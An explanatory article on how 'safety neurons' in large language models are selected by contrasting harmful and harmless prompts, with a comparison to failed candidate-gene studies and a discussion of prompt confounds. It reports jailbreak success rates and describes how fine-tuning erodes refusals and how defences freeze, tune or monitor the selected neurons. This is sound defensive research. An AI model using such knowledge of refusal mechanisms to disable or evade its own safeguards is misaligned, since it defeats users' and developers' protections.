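# Are "safety neurons" a reliable finding? The statistics of selecting units by harmful versus harmless prompts

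## How safety neurons are picked and what is claimed for them

A safety neuron is a small component of a large language model that researchers have picked out as relevant to how the model detects or refuses harmful requests. Developers train these models, which power chatbots, to decline some requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon, and researchers try to find which parts of the network that training changed. They usually run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record how strongly each component responds, and keep the components whose average response differs most between the two sets.

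Comparing harmful with harmless prompts will always put some of a model's several hundred thousand neurons at the top of the ranking, whether or not any of them has to do with safety. A few hundred prompts also cover only a small share of the ways people can ask for harmful things. A set of safety neurons is a reliable finding only if roughly the same neurons are selected with new prompts, in models retrained from a different random start, and after fine-tuning (further training on new data). Whether the published sets meet that standard depends first on how researchers chose them.

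### Neurons, refusal training and prompt sets

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) then transforms each position separately. In most current models the feed-forward layer computes

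$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for one token. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn $x$ into a much longer list. The layer applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the list from $W_{\text{gate}}$, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses $W_{\text{down}}$ to return the result to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the long product, and its activation is the number in that entry. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition. It is appealing partly because each neuron has its own column of $W_{\text{down}}$, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the model's running representation in proportion to its activation. Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons,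 for a total of 352,256. Google's Gemma-7B has 688,128.

Other groups count neurons differently. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the outputs of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ as separate neurons, which gives 1,060,864 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call any row or column of a weight matrix a neuron, including those in attention layers. The word "unit" covers all of these. A figure of 5 per cent of neurons and a figure of under 1 per cent of parameters may therefore refer to quite different objects, even though both are reported for safety neurons.

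A model learns to refuse mostly in the training that comes after it has learned to predict text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then train it to prefer the better of two answers, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Safety data pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

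The prompts used to find safety neurons mostly come from existing datasets. Researchers often take the harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public lists of harmful requests built for testing models, and many take the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The prompts used to score and select the units are called the identification set. This set is usually small. *Tripwire*, for instance, uses 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

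### The basic selection, step by step

The simplest procedure has six steps.

1. Assemble a harmful and a harmless prompt set.
2. Run every prompt through the model and record each neuron's activation at a chosen token. Zhao and colleagues in *Tripwire* take the last token of the prompt, because attention has by then gathered information from everything before it.
3. For each neuron, average the activations over the harmful prompts and, separately, over the harmless ones.
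4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the mean difference.
5. Rank all neurons by that difference.
6. Keep the k highest. This is top-k selection, and the researcher sets k.

Four statistical ideas are enough to judge the outcome. The sample mean is the average over the prompts someone happened to use, and it estimates the average over all prompts of that kind. The standard deviation measures how far a neuron's activation strays from its own mean from one prompt to the next. The standard error measures how far the estimated mean difference would stray if someone repeated the study with fresh prompts of the same kind:

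$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_h^2}{n_h}+\frac{s_b^2}{n_b}}$$

where $s_h$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations on harmful and harmless (benign) prompts and $n_h$ and $n_b$ the numbers of prompts. Four times as many prompts halve it. Dividing the mean difference by its standard error gives a t-statistic, and from that a p-value: the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Finally, the effect size divides the mean difference by the standard deviation instead. It expresses how well the neuron separates the two kinds of prompt, and more prompts do not make it grow.

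Take five invented neurons, measured on 200 prompts a side, each with the same standard deviation on both sides.

| Neuron | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Standard error | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.300 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.100 | −0.50 |
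| D | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| E | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.03 |

With k = 2, the basic procedure keeps neurons A and B. A is a poor choice. Its difference is only twice its standard error (p is about 0.05), so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 1.2, and A ranks first largely because its activations are large and vary widely. If activations are normally distributed, a random harmful prompt activates A more than a random harmless one about 56% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure for D is 92%, but the procedure drops D because all its activations are small. Ranking by effect size would have kept D and B.

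The example also shows that a small p-value means little at this sample size. With 200 prompts in each group, an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### Four scoring rules

Published methods depart from the basic procedure in what they compare and in how they turn the comparison into a score. The nearest to it is that of Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, and they look for safety neurons in the "shared" blocks that process every token. Their identification set holds 720 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench against 720 from Alpaca and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. For neuron j they compute the mean difference $\Delta_j$ and then a z-score,

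$$z_j=\frac{|\Delta_j|-m}{s}$$

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of $|\Delta|$ over all the neurons in the same block. They keep every neuron with a z-score above 2.0.

The s in this z-score's denominator is the spread between neurons, not the noise from one prompt to the next, so the z-score is not a significance test. If the five neurons above had produced the same means on 20 prompts a side instead of 200, the standard errors would have roughly tripled, but every z-score would have been the same. The rule also selects a fairly steady share of neurons whatever the data contain. If no neuron truly differed and all the measured differences were normally distributed noise with the same spread, about 4.5 per cent of neurons would still clear the cut-off. Meng and colleagues note that safety neurons typically make up 1 to 3 per cent of a block, but that small share follows largely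 from the threshold and is weak evidence that safety is concentrated anywhere. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it ranks neuron C, which is less active on harmful prompts, above B.

Chen and colleagues compare two models instead of two prompt sets. They take a model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after safety training with DPO, have both read the same prompts and answers, and score neuron i by the root-mean-square change in its activation:

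$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{SFT}}(t)-a_i^{\text{DPO}}(t)\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over the T tokens of the answers, about 40,000 from 200 prompts. The comparison makes sense only if neuron i plays the same role in both models, so the team used a training technique that rescales activations without changing the underlying weights. They kept the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, which make up 5.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama-2-7B and 2.9 per cent in Gemma-7B.

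This score uses no harmless prompts. It finds neurons whose activity changed with safety training, whatever the reason. Because the changes are squared, increases and decreases don't cancel, so a neuron that moves up on some tokens and down on others can score as high as one that shifts consistently. Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on a model trained for helpfulness and found that around 15,000 of the neurons it picked were also on the safety list. They interpret the overlap as explaining why safety training can reduce helpfulness. It could also mean that the score mostly picks neurons that either kind of preference training tends to change.

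The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues scores a unit by what happens without it. For a harmful query x, they set the unit N to zero and measure how far the layer's output moves:

$$I_N(x)=\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

where h(x) is the layer's normal output and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ its output with N switched off. A unit counts as a safety neuron if this distance exceeds a threshold for every harmful query in the collection. Each added query can only shrink the set, so its size depends on how many queries the researchers used. Again there is no harmless side: a unit that matters for reading any English sentence would pass. The team deals with this separately in one of its applications, where it runs the same procedure on Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons" and drops those from the safety set. The remainder turned out to be too small to protect the model fully.

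Li, Su and colleagues (2026) call this method SafeNeuron in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, but Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same name for an unrelated method of their own in *SafeNeuron*.

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, return to harmful against harmless prompts but score all the neurons of a layer together. They record each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, on the ground that an average over tokens would dilute a signal that appears at one telling word. Then they fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of activations whether the prompt is harmful:

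$$p(x)=\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\tilde a_i(x)+b\Big)$$

Here $\tilde a_i(x)$ is neuron i's peak activation. The method standardizes the weights $w_i$ within each layer and keeps neurons whose weight is positive and unusually large.

Unlike a mean difference, a probe weight reflects what a neuron adds to the prediction given all the others, so two neurons that carry the same signal may share the weight, or one may take all of it. In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to probe-based selection in general. A layer has thousands of neurons, and when neurons outnumber prompts, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. The probe can then classify very well even though its largest weights depend on details of the fitting. How much this undermines a particular set of selected neurons depends on the number of prompts and on how the fitting procedure chooses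 among equally good solutions. *Tripwire* instead tests each neuron separately with a t-test.

| Method | What it compares | Score | Harmful against harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Two prompt sets | Absolute mean difference, as a z-score across neurons | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One model before and after safety training | Root-mean-square change in activation | No |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | The model with and without the unit | Shift in the layer's output on every harmful query | No |
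| Behrouzi and colleagues | Two prompt sets | Weight in a linear probe | Yes, but jointly across neurons |

Only two of the four methods compare a unit's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. There is no reason to expect all four to pick the same neurons, even in the same model.

### What the sets are for, and the cost of a wrong one

Most of this work aims at defences. Fine-tuning a model on new material can erode its refusals even when the material is harmless, and one remedy is to freeze the safety neurons so that training cannot change them. Li and colleagues describe this as a central motive for locating safety regions. Meng and colleagues penalise changes to the selected neurons rather than preventing them. If the selection misses neurons that matter for refusal, training can still erode refusals by changing those neurons, and the developer has a false sense of protection. Including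 neurons that do other work leaves the model less room to learn the new task.

Selective tuning instead trains the safety neurons and freezes everything else. Zhao and colleagues report that their 2025 method, with 50 training documents, cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0 per cent. Behrouzi and colleagues report that their method cut the average rate across ten text models from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent. When they ran the 2025 method on the same models under their own, harder test, attacks succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time on average, more often than with no treatment.

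Good results from tuning are weak evidence that the right neurons were selected, because training can put a behaviour into neurons that had no part in it before. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues applied their tuning to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. Before tuning, 98.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, so the selected neurons were not producing reliable refusals. Tuning reduced that figure to 5.3 per cent.

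A set of safety neurons can meet a lower standard if it is used only for monitoring. Chen and colleagues used the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the last token of the prompt to train a classifier that predicts whether the answer will be harmful before the model writes it. The classifier was trained on one collection of prompts, and its accuracy averaged 79.4 per cent across four others. A monitor needs neurons that carry information about harm, but a few useless ones do little damage as long as the classifier still works on new prompts.

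Selection errors matter more when the neurons are used to intervene on the running model. When a detector flags a request, *Tripwire* holds the selected neurons at their average activation on harmful prompts, so that the model behaves as though it had recognized a harmful request and refuses. Zhao and colleagues point out in that paper that a wrongly selected neuron contributes nothing to the defence and only damages the model's normal abilities.

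### Four claims of rising strength

Papers on safety neurons move easily between statements that need very different evidence. It helps to separate four of them:

1. The units differ on these prompts.
2. They differ on harmful requests in general.
3. They cause refusal.
4. Refusal happens in these units and nowhere else.

A unit's activations will almost always differ somewhat between two sets of prompts, so finding a difference on the prompts at hand is a very weak test. *Tripwire* reports that activations on harmful and benign prompts differ statistically for almost every neuron. This difference alone can't single out a few neurons, which is why its selection method also needs a fixed limit on how many it picks.

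The identification set alone cannot show that the units respond to harmful requests in general. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, wording and length as well as in harmfulness, and a neuron that tracks any of these will show a mean difference. A small p-value does not rule this out, because it concerns new prompts drawn from the same two sources, which would have the same differences in wording. The general claim needs a measurement on a confirmation set, which consists of separate prompts that were not used in selection and preferably come from other sources.

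A neuron may respond to harmful requests without influencing the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues conjecture in *Tripwire* that safety neurons both detect harm and trigger refusal, but activity recorded on prompts cannot distinguish these roles. That requires changing the neurons and observing the model's behaviour. The 2025 method of Zhao and colleagues switches units off during selection, but it scores the change in a layer's output, which may not make refusal more or less likely. Several teams have tested behaviour directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, copied the activations of their selected neurons from the safety-trained model into the one without safety training and recovered most of the safety gain.

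Zhao and colleagues set out in 2025 to verify the strongest claim, that their neurons are "exclusively responsible for handling safety". For that to be true, changing these neurons must change refusal without affecting other abilities, and no other set may have the same effect. Li and colleagues propose three similar criteria, which they call reliability, locality and convergent identifiability. The last means that different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same region. In their reading of the literature, most studies had checked the first two to some extent, but the third remained unverified.

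Several newer defences are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety has a single fixed location in a model. Wang and colleagues freeze the safety neurons during preference training so that the model has to develop backup safety mechanisms elsewhere. For the same purpose, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gradually removes the identified neurons during training, and *NeuronGuard* (2026) suppresses them. All three methods assume that refusal is concentrated in a few neurons, but they succeed only if it can be moved. *NeuronGuard* also recomputes its set at regular intervals, because a set fixed at the start of training "quickly becomes stale". If so, a list of safety neurons describes one model at one stage of its training, but a developer who wants to freeze the listed neurons through months of later fine-tuning needs the list to stay accurate for much longer.

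## Why candidate-gene findings failed to replicate, and what genetics changed

From the 1990s on, geneticists published hundreds of reports linking single genes to common diseases, and most of the links failed when other groups tested them. Like many searches for safety neurons, the early studies compared two groups on a small sample and singled out a component because it differed between them. Geneticists later retested some of the best-known claims on samples about a thousand times larger, and now have a fair idea of how many were wrong and why.

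People's DNA differs at millions of places, called variants or polymorphisms, and the alternative versions at one place are called alleles. In a candidate-gene study, a researcher guesses from biology which gene might matter for a disease, picks one variant in it, and checks whether people with the disease carry one allele more often than people without it. Most groups could study only a handful of variants until chips appeared that could cheaply read hundreds of thousands at once.

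### The serotonin transporter and depression

The most studied variant in depression research is 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA beside the gene for the serotonin transporter, which carries the signalling chemical serotonin back into nerve cells. The variant was a reasonable candidate because common antidepressants act on this transporter, and the short allele makes the gene less active than the long one does. But early studies disagreed on whether people with the short allele were depressed more often.

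Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, proposed that the short allele matters only for people under stress, which geneticists call a gene-by-environment interaction. Evidence from mice, macaques and human brain imaging supported this idea. They tested it on 847 members of a New Zealand birth cohort, of whom 147 had two short alleles, 435 one and 265 none. They counted stressful events, such as losing a job or a home, between ages 21 and 26, and assessed depression at 26.

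The variant had no direct effect on depression. The p-values for its interaction with stress were 0.02 for self-reported symptoms, 0.056 for a diagnosis, 0.05 for suicidal thoughts or attempts, and below 0.01 for symptoms reported by someone who knew the person. Among people with four or more stressful events, 33 per cent of those with a short allele became depressed (about 30 of 91), against 17 per cent of those without one (about 5 of 29). The gap of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

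Caspi and colleagues were fairly careful. They checked that the same interaction did not "predict" depression at 18 or 21, before the events had happened, and they wrote that speculation about clinical uses was premature until others had replicated the result. More than a hundred publications then examined the question. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, did not settle it. Two with strict inclusion rules found no interaction, while two that included many more studies found strong evidence for one. Critics objected that the larger two had counted studies with effects in the opposite direction as support.

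Culverhouse and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, tried to prevent such disputes. They published their analysis protocol first, invited every group with suitable data, published or not, and had each group run the same script. The 31 datasets covered 38,802 people of European ancestry. Women and people exposed to stress had a clearly higher risk of depression, as expected, so the data could reveal real effects. The interaction between childhood maltreatment and the short allele had a p-value of 0.49 for lifetime depression, and the estimates for current depression were in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. The team concluded that any interaction must be modest and limited to special circumstances.

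In the largest test, *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) searched the biomedical literature and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of them, a single variant dominated the literature. The team tested each of these variants against eight measures of depression, and for interactions with several kinds of trauma and hardship. They registered their main analysis plan in advance. Their data came from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, and from an international consortium. The full sample was 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each subsample.

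The significance threshold was a lenient 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrects for the number of variants but not for the many ways of testing each one. Of roughly 120 tests for a direct effect, one passed: a variant in the gene COMT, which changed the severity score by less than 2 per cent per copy. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 passes in that many tests. None of the roughly 500 interaction tests passed. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66, but its interaction with 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no effect. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly related to depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, showed an association in the consortium data, but not in UK Biobank.

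Border and colleagues used simulations to test whether very large studies measure depression too crudely to detect candidate-gene effects, as defenders of those genes had argued. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss, their sample would almost certainly have revealed an effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding. A remaining weakness is that UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR directly. The team inferred it from nearby DNA with an estimated accuracy of at least 92 per cent, which is high enough not to hide an effect of the size originally reported.

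### How many early findings survived

Genetic associations with other diseases also replicated poorly. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, only 6 had replicated consistently.

Well over half of the other 160 associations had turned up again at least once. A false association has a 5 per cent chance of reaching p < 0.05 in each honest repeat, so it would need about 14 repeats for an even chance of a single success. So some of these associations were real but weak, or the repeats were producing false positives at well above 5 per cent, and probably both were true. Either way, one successful repeat among several attempts was poor evidence that an association was real.

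Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed the 103 studies of candidate gene-by-environment interactions in psychiatry published between 2000 and 2009. Border and colleagues cite the review's main result that 96 per cent of first reports were statistically significant, compared with 27 per cent of replication attempts. Failed replication attempts also had larger samples than successful ones. Even if every hypothesis had been true, a 96 per cent success rate would have required nearly every study to be large enough to detect its effect, but the median study had 345 participants.

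Some candidate-gene findings replicated well. The APOE4 allele of APOE, a gene involved in transporting fats, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Alzforum, a news and reference site for Alzheimer's research, describes it as the strongest and most consistent risk factor, at least in people of European ancestry. Small studies can find a real effect when it is strong enough, and many studies found this one before genome-wide scans confirmed it.

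APOE also shows that an association can replicate without identifying the causal variant. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a harmless variant close to a harmful one will show the same association with the disease. For some time researchers disputed whether APOE4 or a variant in the nearby gene TOMM40 was responsible, until two large studies pointed to APOE4. The same problem arises when one neuron's activity closely follows another's, and repeating the measurement will not show which neuron is responsible.

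### Six causes of failure

**Small true effects.** The genes had much smaller effects than researchers had assumed. In a scan of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence for a link to depression had an odds ratio of only 1.044. Border and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at p < 0.05.

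A study has **low power** when it is unlikely to detect an effect of a given size. With 345 people, a study has about a 6 per cent chance of detecting that variant's effect, barely above the 5 per cent chance of a significant result if there were no effect. About a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction, and significant results would greatly overstate the size of the effect, a tendency known as the winner's curse.

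**Lenient thresholds.** A p-value below 0.05 means little if the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of Significance Thresholds for Genomewide Association Scans*, express this with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after a significant result}=\frac{\text{power}}{\alpha}\times\text{odds before}$$

Here α is the significance threshold, and the odds are the odds that an association is real. With 80 per cent power and α = 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds by 16. If the odds were even before, they become 16 to 1. If they were 1 to 100, the finding is still false about six times out of seven. At 6 per cent power the multiplier falls to 1.2, so a significant result is almost no evidence of a real association. Researchers chose candidate genes for good biological reasons, but those reasons evidently raised the odds much less than the researchers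 believed.

Flexible analysis makes false positives more likely, because a researcher can define depression in several ways, count different kinds of stress, group the genotypes differently or look only at women. In Border and colleagues' results, 9 of the 16 variants, including 5-HTTLPR, had a p-value below 0.05 in at least one interaction test, but none of these results survived correction for multiple testing. Nine teams could each have published a significant interaction for a different variant, even though, as far as anyone can tell, the data contained no real interactions.

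Journals and authors preferred positive results, so readers saw only a selected part of the evidence. The gap between 96 and 27 per cent is hard to explain without this publication bias. The papers also provided less independent evidence than their number suggested. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 papers on gene-by-environment interactions, reports that about 70 per cent of them used samples that also appeared in other papers.

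If people with a disease differ in ancestry from those without it, any variant that is more common in one ancestry can appear to cause the disease. This problem is called population stratification. Suppose 20 per cent of population A and 60 per cent of population B carry a variant that has no effect on health. If 30 per cent of the patients come from A and 70 per cent from B, 48 per cent of the patients will carry it. If the healthy comparison group has the opposite mix, 32 per cent of that group will carry it. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the standard error but leaves the 16-point gap in place. Researchers can correct for stratification by comparing people of similar ancestry or by adjusting for ancestry statistically. Caspi and colleagues restricted their sample to people of similar ancestry, so stratification is not a likely explanation of their result.

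### What geneticists changed

Cheap genotyping let researchers test hundreds of thousands or millions of variants in a genome-wide association study, without choosing a gene in advance. Most of these variants are single-letter differences in DNA, known as SNPs. Running so many tests makes the multiple-testing problem much larger, but researchers know how many tests they ran and can correct for them. They could not do this for candidate-gene findings, because nobody knew how many tests had gone unpublished.

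The usual threshold for such a scan is p < 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dudbridge and Gusnanto trace it to a 1996 proposal by Risch and Merikangas, who imagined a study of 100,000 genes with five SNPs in each and a test for each of the two alleles. That makes a million tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of even one false positive by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{100{,}000\times5\times2}=5\times10^{-8}$$

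Humans have far fewer than 100,000 genes, but the threshold remained in use because later calculations using other methods gave nearly the same figure. Neighbouring SNPs are correlated, so testing a million of them is equivalent to fewer than a million independent tests. In 2005 the International HapMap Consortium, which mapped common human genetic variation, estimated about 150 effectively independent tests for every 500,000 letters of DNA. That comes to 900,000 tests over a genome of three billion letters, and a threshold of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

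Dudbridge and Gusnanto took DNA data from 2,989 British people in two control groups, randomly labelled half of them "cases", and tested about 359,000 SNPs. Because the labels were random, any association was false. They repeated this 10,000 times, and in 5 per cent of the repeats the smallest p-value was below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Using that threshold for those SNPs therefore keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 per cent. They then extrapolated to a scan covering every common variant and obtained a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They preferred this stricter figure because a SNP's chance of being truly associated with a disease doesn't depend on how many other SNPs a chip measures.

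Such a strict threshold requires very large samples, so formerly competing research groups began to pool their data in consortia. The threshold does not protect against biased comparisons, which can produce extremely small p-values. MR Dictionary, a reference work on genetic methods, calls the threshold arbitrary and regards replication in an independent sample as the main mark of a reliable association.

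People also had to agree on what counted as replication. Two American research agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, convened a working group that published criteria in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007). A positive replication should

- have a large enough sample to tell the proposed effect from no effect;
- preferably use independent data, rather than one good sample split into two weak ones;
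- study the same or a very similar trait in a similar population;
- find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, at the same SNP or one almost perfectly correlated with it;
- reach significance first with the genetic model of the original study;
- where possible, give a smaller p-value when combined with the original data.

Because a replication had to show the same SNP and the same direction of effect, an association with a different SNP in the same gene, or one in the opposite direction, no longer counted. Several groups had claimed to confirm a link between schizophrenia and the gene DTNBP1, but they reported different risk alleles, so it was unclear whether they had confirmed one another's findings. The working group also urged journals to publish well-conducted negative studies and asked authors to disclose all known replication attempts, including failed ones.

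### How far the comparison with neurons goes

The choice of prompts can create a problem much like population stratification. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in wording, length and topic, much as patients and controls may differ in ancestry, and adding more prompts from the same two sources will not remove the difference.

Flexible analysis is also a problem in the search for safety neurons. Researchers choose the token, the score, the cut-off and the prompt sets, and can try many combinations in an afternoon. Reporting only the combination with the cleanest result is the same mistake as reporting only the definition of depression that gave a significant association.

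The comparison of sample sizes needs more care, because two hundred harmful and two hundred harmless prompts are plenty to detect a large difference in one neuron's activity. Studies tend to use few prompt sources and few models, so a study may include thousands of prompts but only two datasets and a single training run. When many teams draw on AdvBench, their results agree partly because their prompts come from the same dataset.

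In other respects, a search for safety neurons is quite unlike a candidate-gene study. It usually scans every neuron, so the number of tests is known and the researcher doesn't depend on a biological hunch. This makes it more like a genome-wide scan, though researchers often don't follow the rules that geneticists adopted for those scans. Replication is also much faster. UK Biobank took four years to recruit its volunteers, but running a few hundred new prompts through a model takes minutes, so researchers have little excuse for publishing a set of neurons without testing it on new prompts. Retraining the model from a new random start takes much more computation.

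Genetic variants also differ from neurons in their effects. Most variants have almost no influence on a given disease, and the difficulty is finding the few that matter. Neurons' activations can differ strongly between harmful and harmless prompts, and Zhao and colleagues reported in *Tripwire* that almost all neurons differ to some degree. The genome-wide threshold of p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ would therefore be a poor filter. With 200 prompts a side, a neuron passes if its mean activations differ by a little over half a standard deviation, and with 2,000 a side, less than a fifth is enough. A stricter threshold protects against chance differences, but many of the unwanted neurons will have real differences unrelated to harm.

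Geneticists also have an advantage over neuron researchers because a SNP has the same position in the genome in every person, so different studies can test the same SNP. Neuron 4,000 in layer 12 of one model need not correspond to neuron 4,000 in layer 12 of another model that started from different random weights. Researchers therefore have to decide which neurons to compare before they can test whether a finding replicates across training runs.

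| Genetic remedy | Does it carry over to neurons? |
|---|---|
| Test everything and report all results | Yes. Researchers can publish the scores of all units as well as the selected ones |
| The 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold | The number does not. Counting every test does |
| Adjustment for ancestry | Yes, as prompts matched on wording, length and topic |
| Independent replication, same variant and direction | Yes. It is cheap for new prompts, costly for new training runs, and needs a way to match neurons across models |
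| Consortium samples | Hardly needed for prompts, but groups could share retrained models |
| Plans registered in advance, null results published | Yes, unchanged |

Neuron researchers can also change a component and observe the effect, which geneticists studying human disease mostly cannot do. The 2007 working group described a replicated association as only the start of a long and costly search for the causal variant. Tests on language models, such as Chen and colleagues' copying of activations between models, are easy enough to run that a claim about causes should not rest on correlation alone.

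## Choosing prompts so that the contrast measures harmfulness

Researchers still usually take harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, compares 450 prompts from AdvBench with 450 from Alpaca. Such sets differ in punctuation as well as in topic, length and wording, and a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones. The differences in punctuation and in the model's responses can also lead researchers to select neurons that do not track harmfulness.

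### How a full stop can look like harm

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a study of 75 small language models. For each model, they averaged the activations at the last token of harmful instructions and of harmless ones, took the difference as a "harm direction", and measured how far each prompt lay along it. In 71 of the 75 models, the identity of the last token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these measurements, so the direction mostly captured how a prompt ended rather than whether it was harmful. This is probably because 84 per cent of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones.

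Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when a prompt ends in a word and 0 when it ends in punctuation, whether or not the prompt is harmful. On prompts like these, its mean difference would be 0.84 − 0.19 = 0.65. With 200 prompts in each set, the standard error is 0.038, so the difference is 17 standard errors from zero, and with 2,000 in each set it is 54. The effect size is 1.7, so ranking by effect size would keep the neuron too.

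In general, if the influences on a neuron simply add up, its expected mean difference is

$$E[\Delta]=h+\sum_k \beta_k\,(p_k^{\text{harmful}}-p_k^{\text{harmless}})$$

Here h is the effect of harmfulness itself, $\beta_k$ is the change in activation when a prompt has feature k, and the p's are the shares of prompts in each set that have that feature. The formula does not depend on the number of prompts, so a larger sample does not help, as with population stratification.

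In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts comes from wording. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to distinguish malicious prompts from everyday instructions in the Alpaca or Dolly datasets. These classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95 per cent, so the task hardly required understanding harm.

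GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labelled these prompts harmless only 8 to 37 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent, so the classifiers had evidently learned how malicious prompts are phrased.

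The harmless versions are odd sentences, and some replacement words were chosen to sound like the originals, which may have made the test harder than it should be. The classifiers combine a model's whole hidden state rather than selecting single neurons, but a neuron ranking based on the same prompts can pick up the same cues. Accuracy was nearly the same for models with and without safety training, so separating the two sets is weak evidence of what safety training changed.

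A third prompt set partly protects against selecting neurons that respond to something other than harmfulness. In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues also run 200 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and discard any neuron whose average on them is closer to its average on harmful prompts than to its average on harmless ones. This removes many neurons with general functions. A neuron that responds to alarming words would still pass, because exam questions seldom contain them.

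### Matched pairs, lookalikes and several sources

The most direct remedy is to give each harmful prompt a harmless twin with the same length, grammar and format. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, score units with 64 matched pairs, on the ground that subtracting one twin from the other cancels the content they share. Pairing also reduces noise. If a neuron's activations on the two twins have correlation r and the same standard deviation s, the standard error for n pairs is

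$$SE=s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With r = 0.6, 80 pairs are as precise as 200 unmatched prompts a side.

Someone has to write a harmless twin for each harmful prompt and check that it reads naturally and is really harmless. If a language model writes the twins, it should also rewrite the harmful prompts, or its style will distinguish the two sets. Matching can also hold other features fixed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 32 prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. The directions it computed from Gemma-2-9B's activations depended mainly on the kind of refusal, so topic is not always the main problem.

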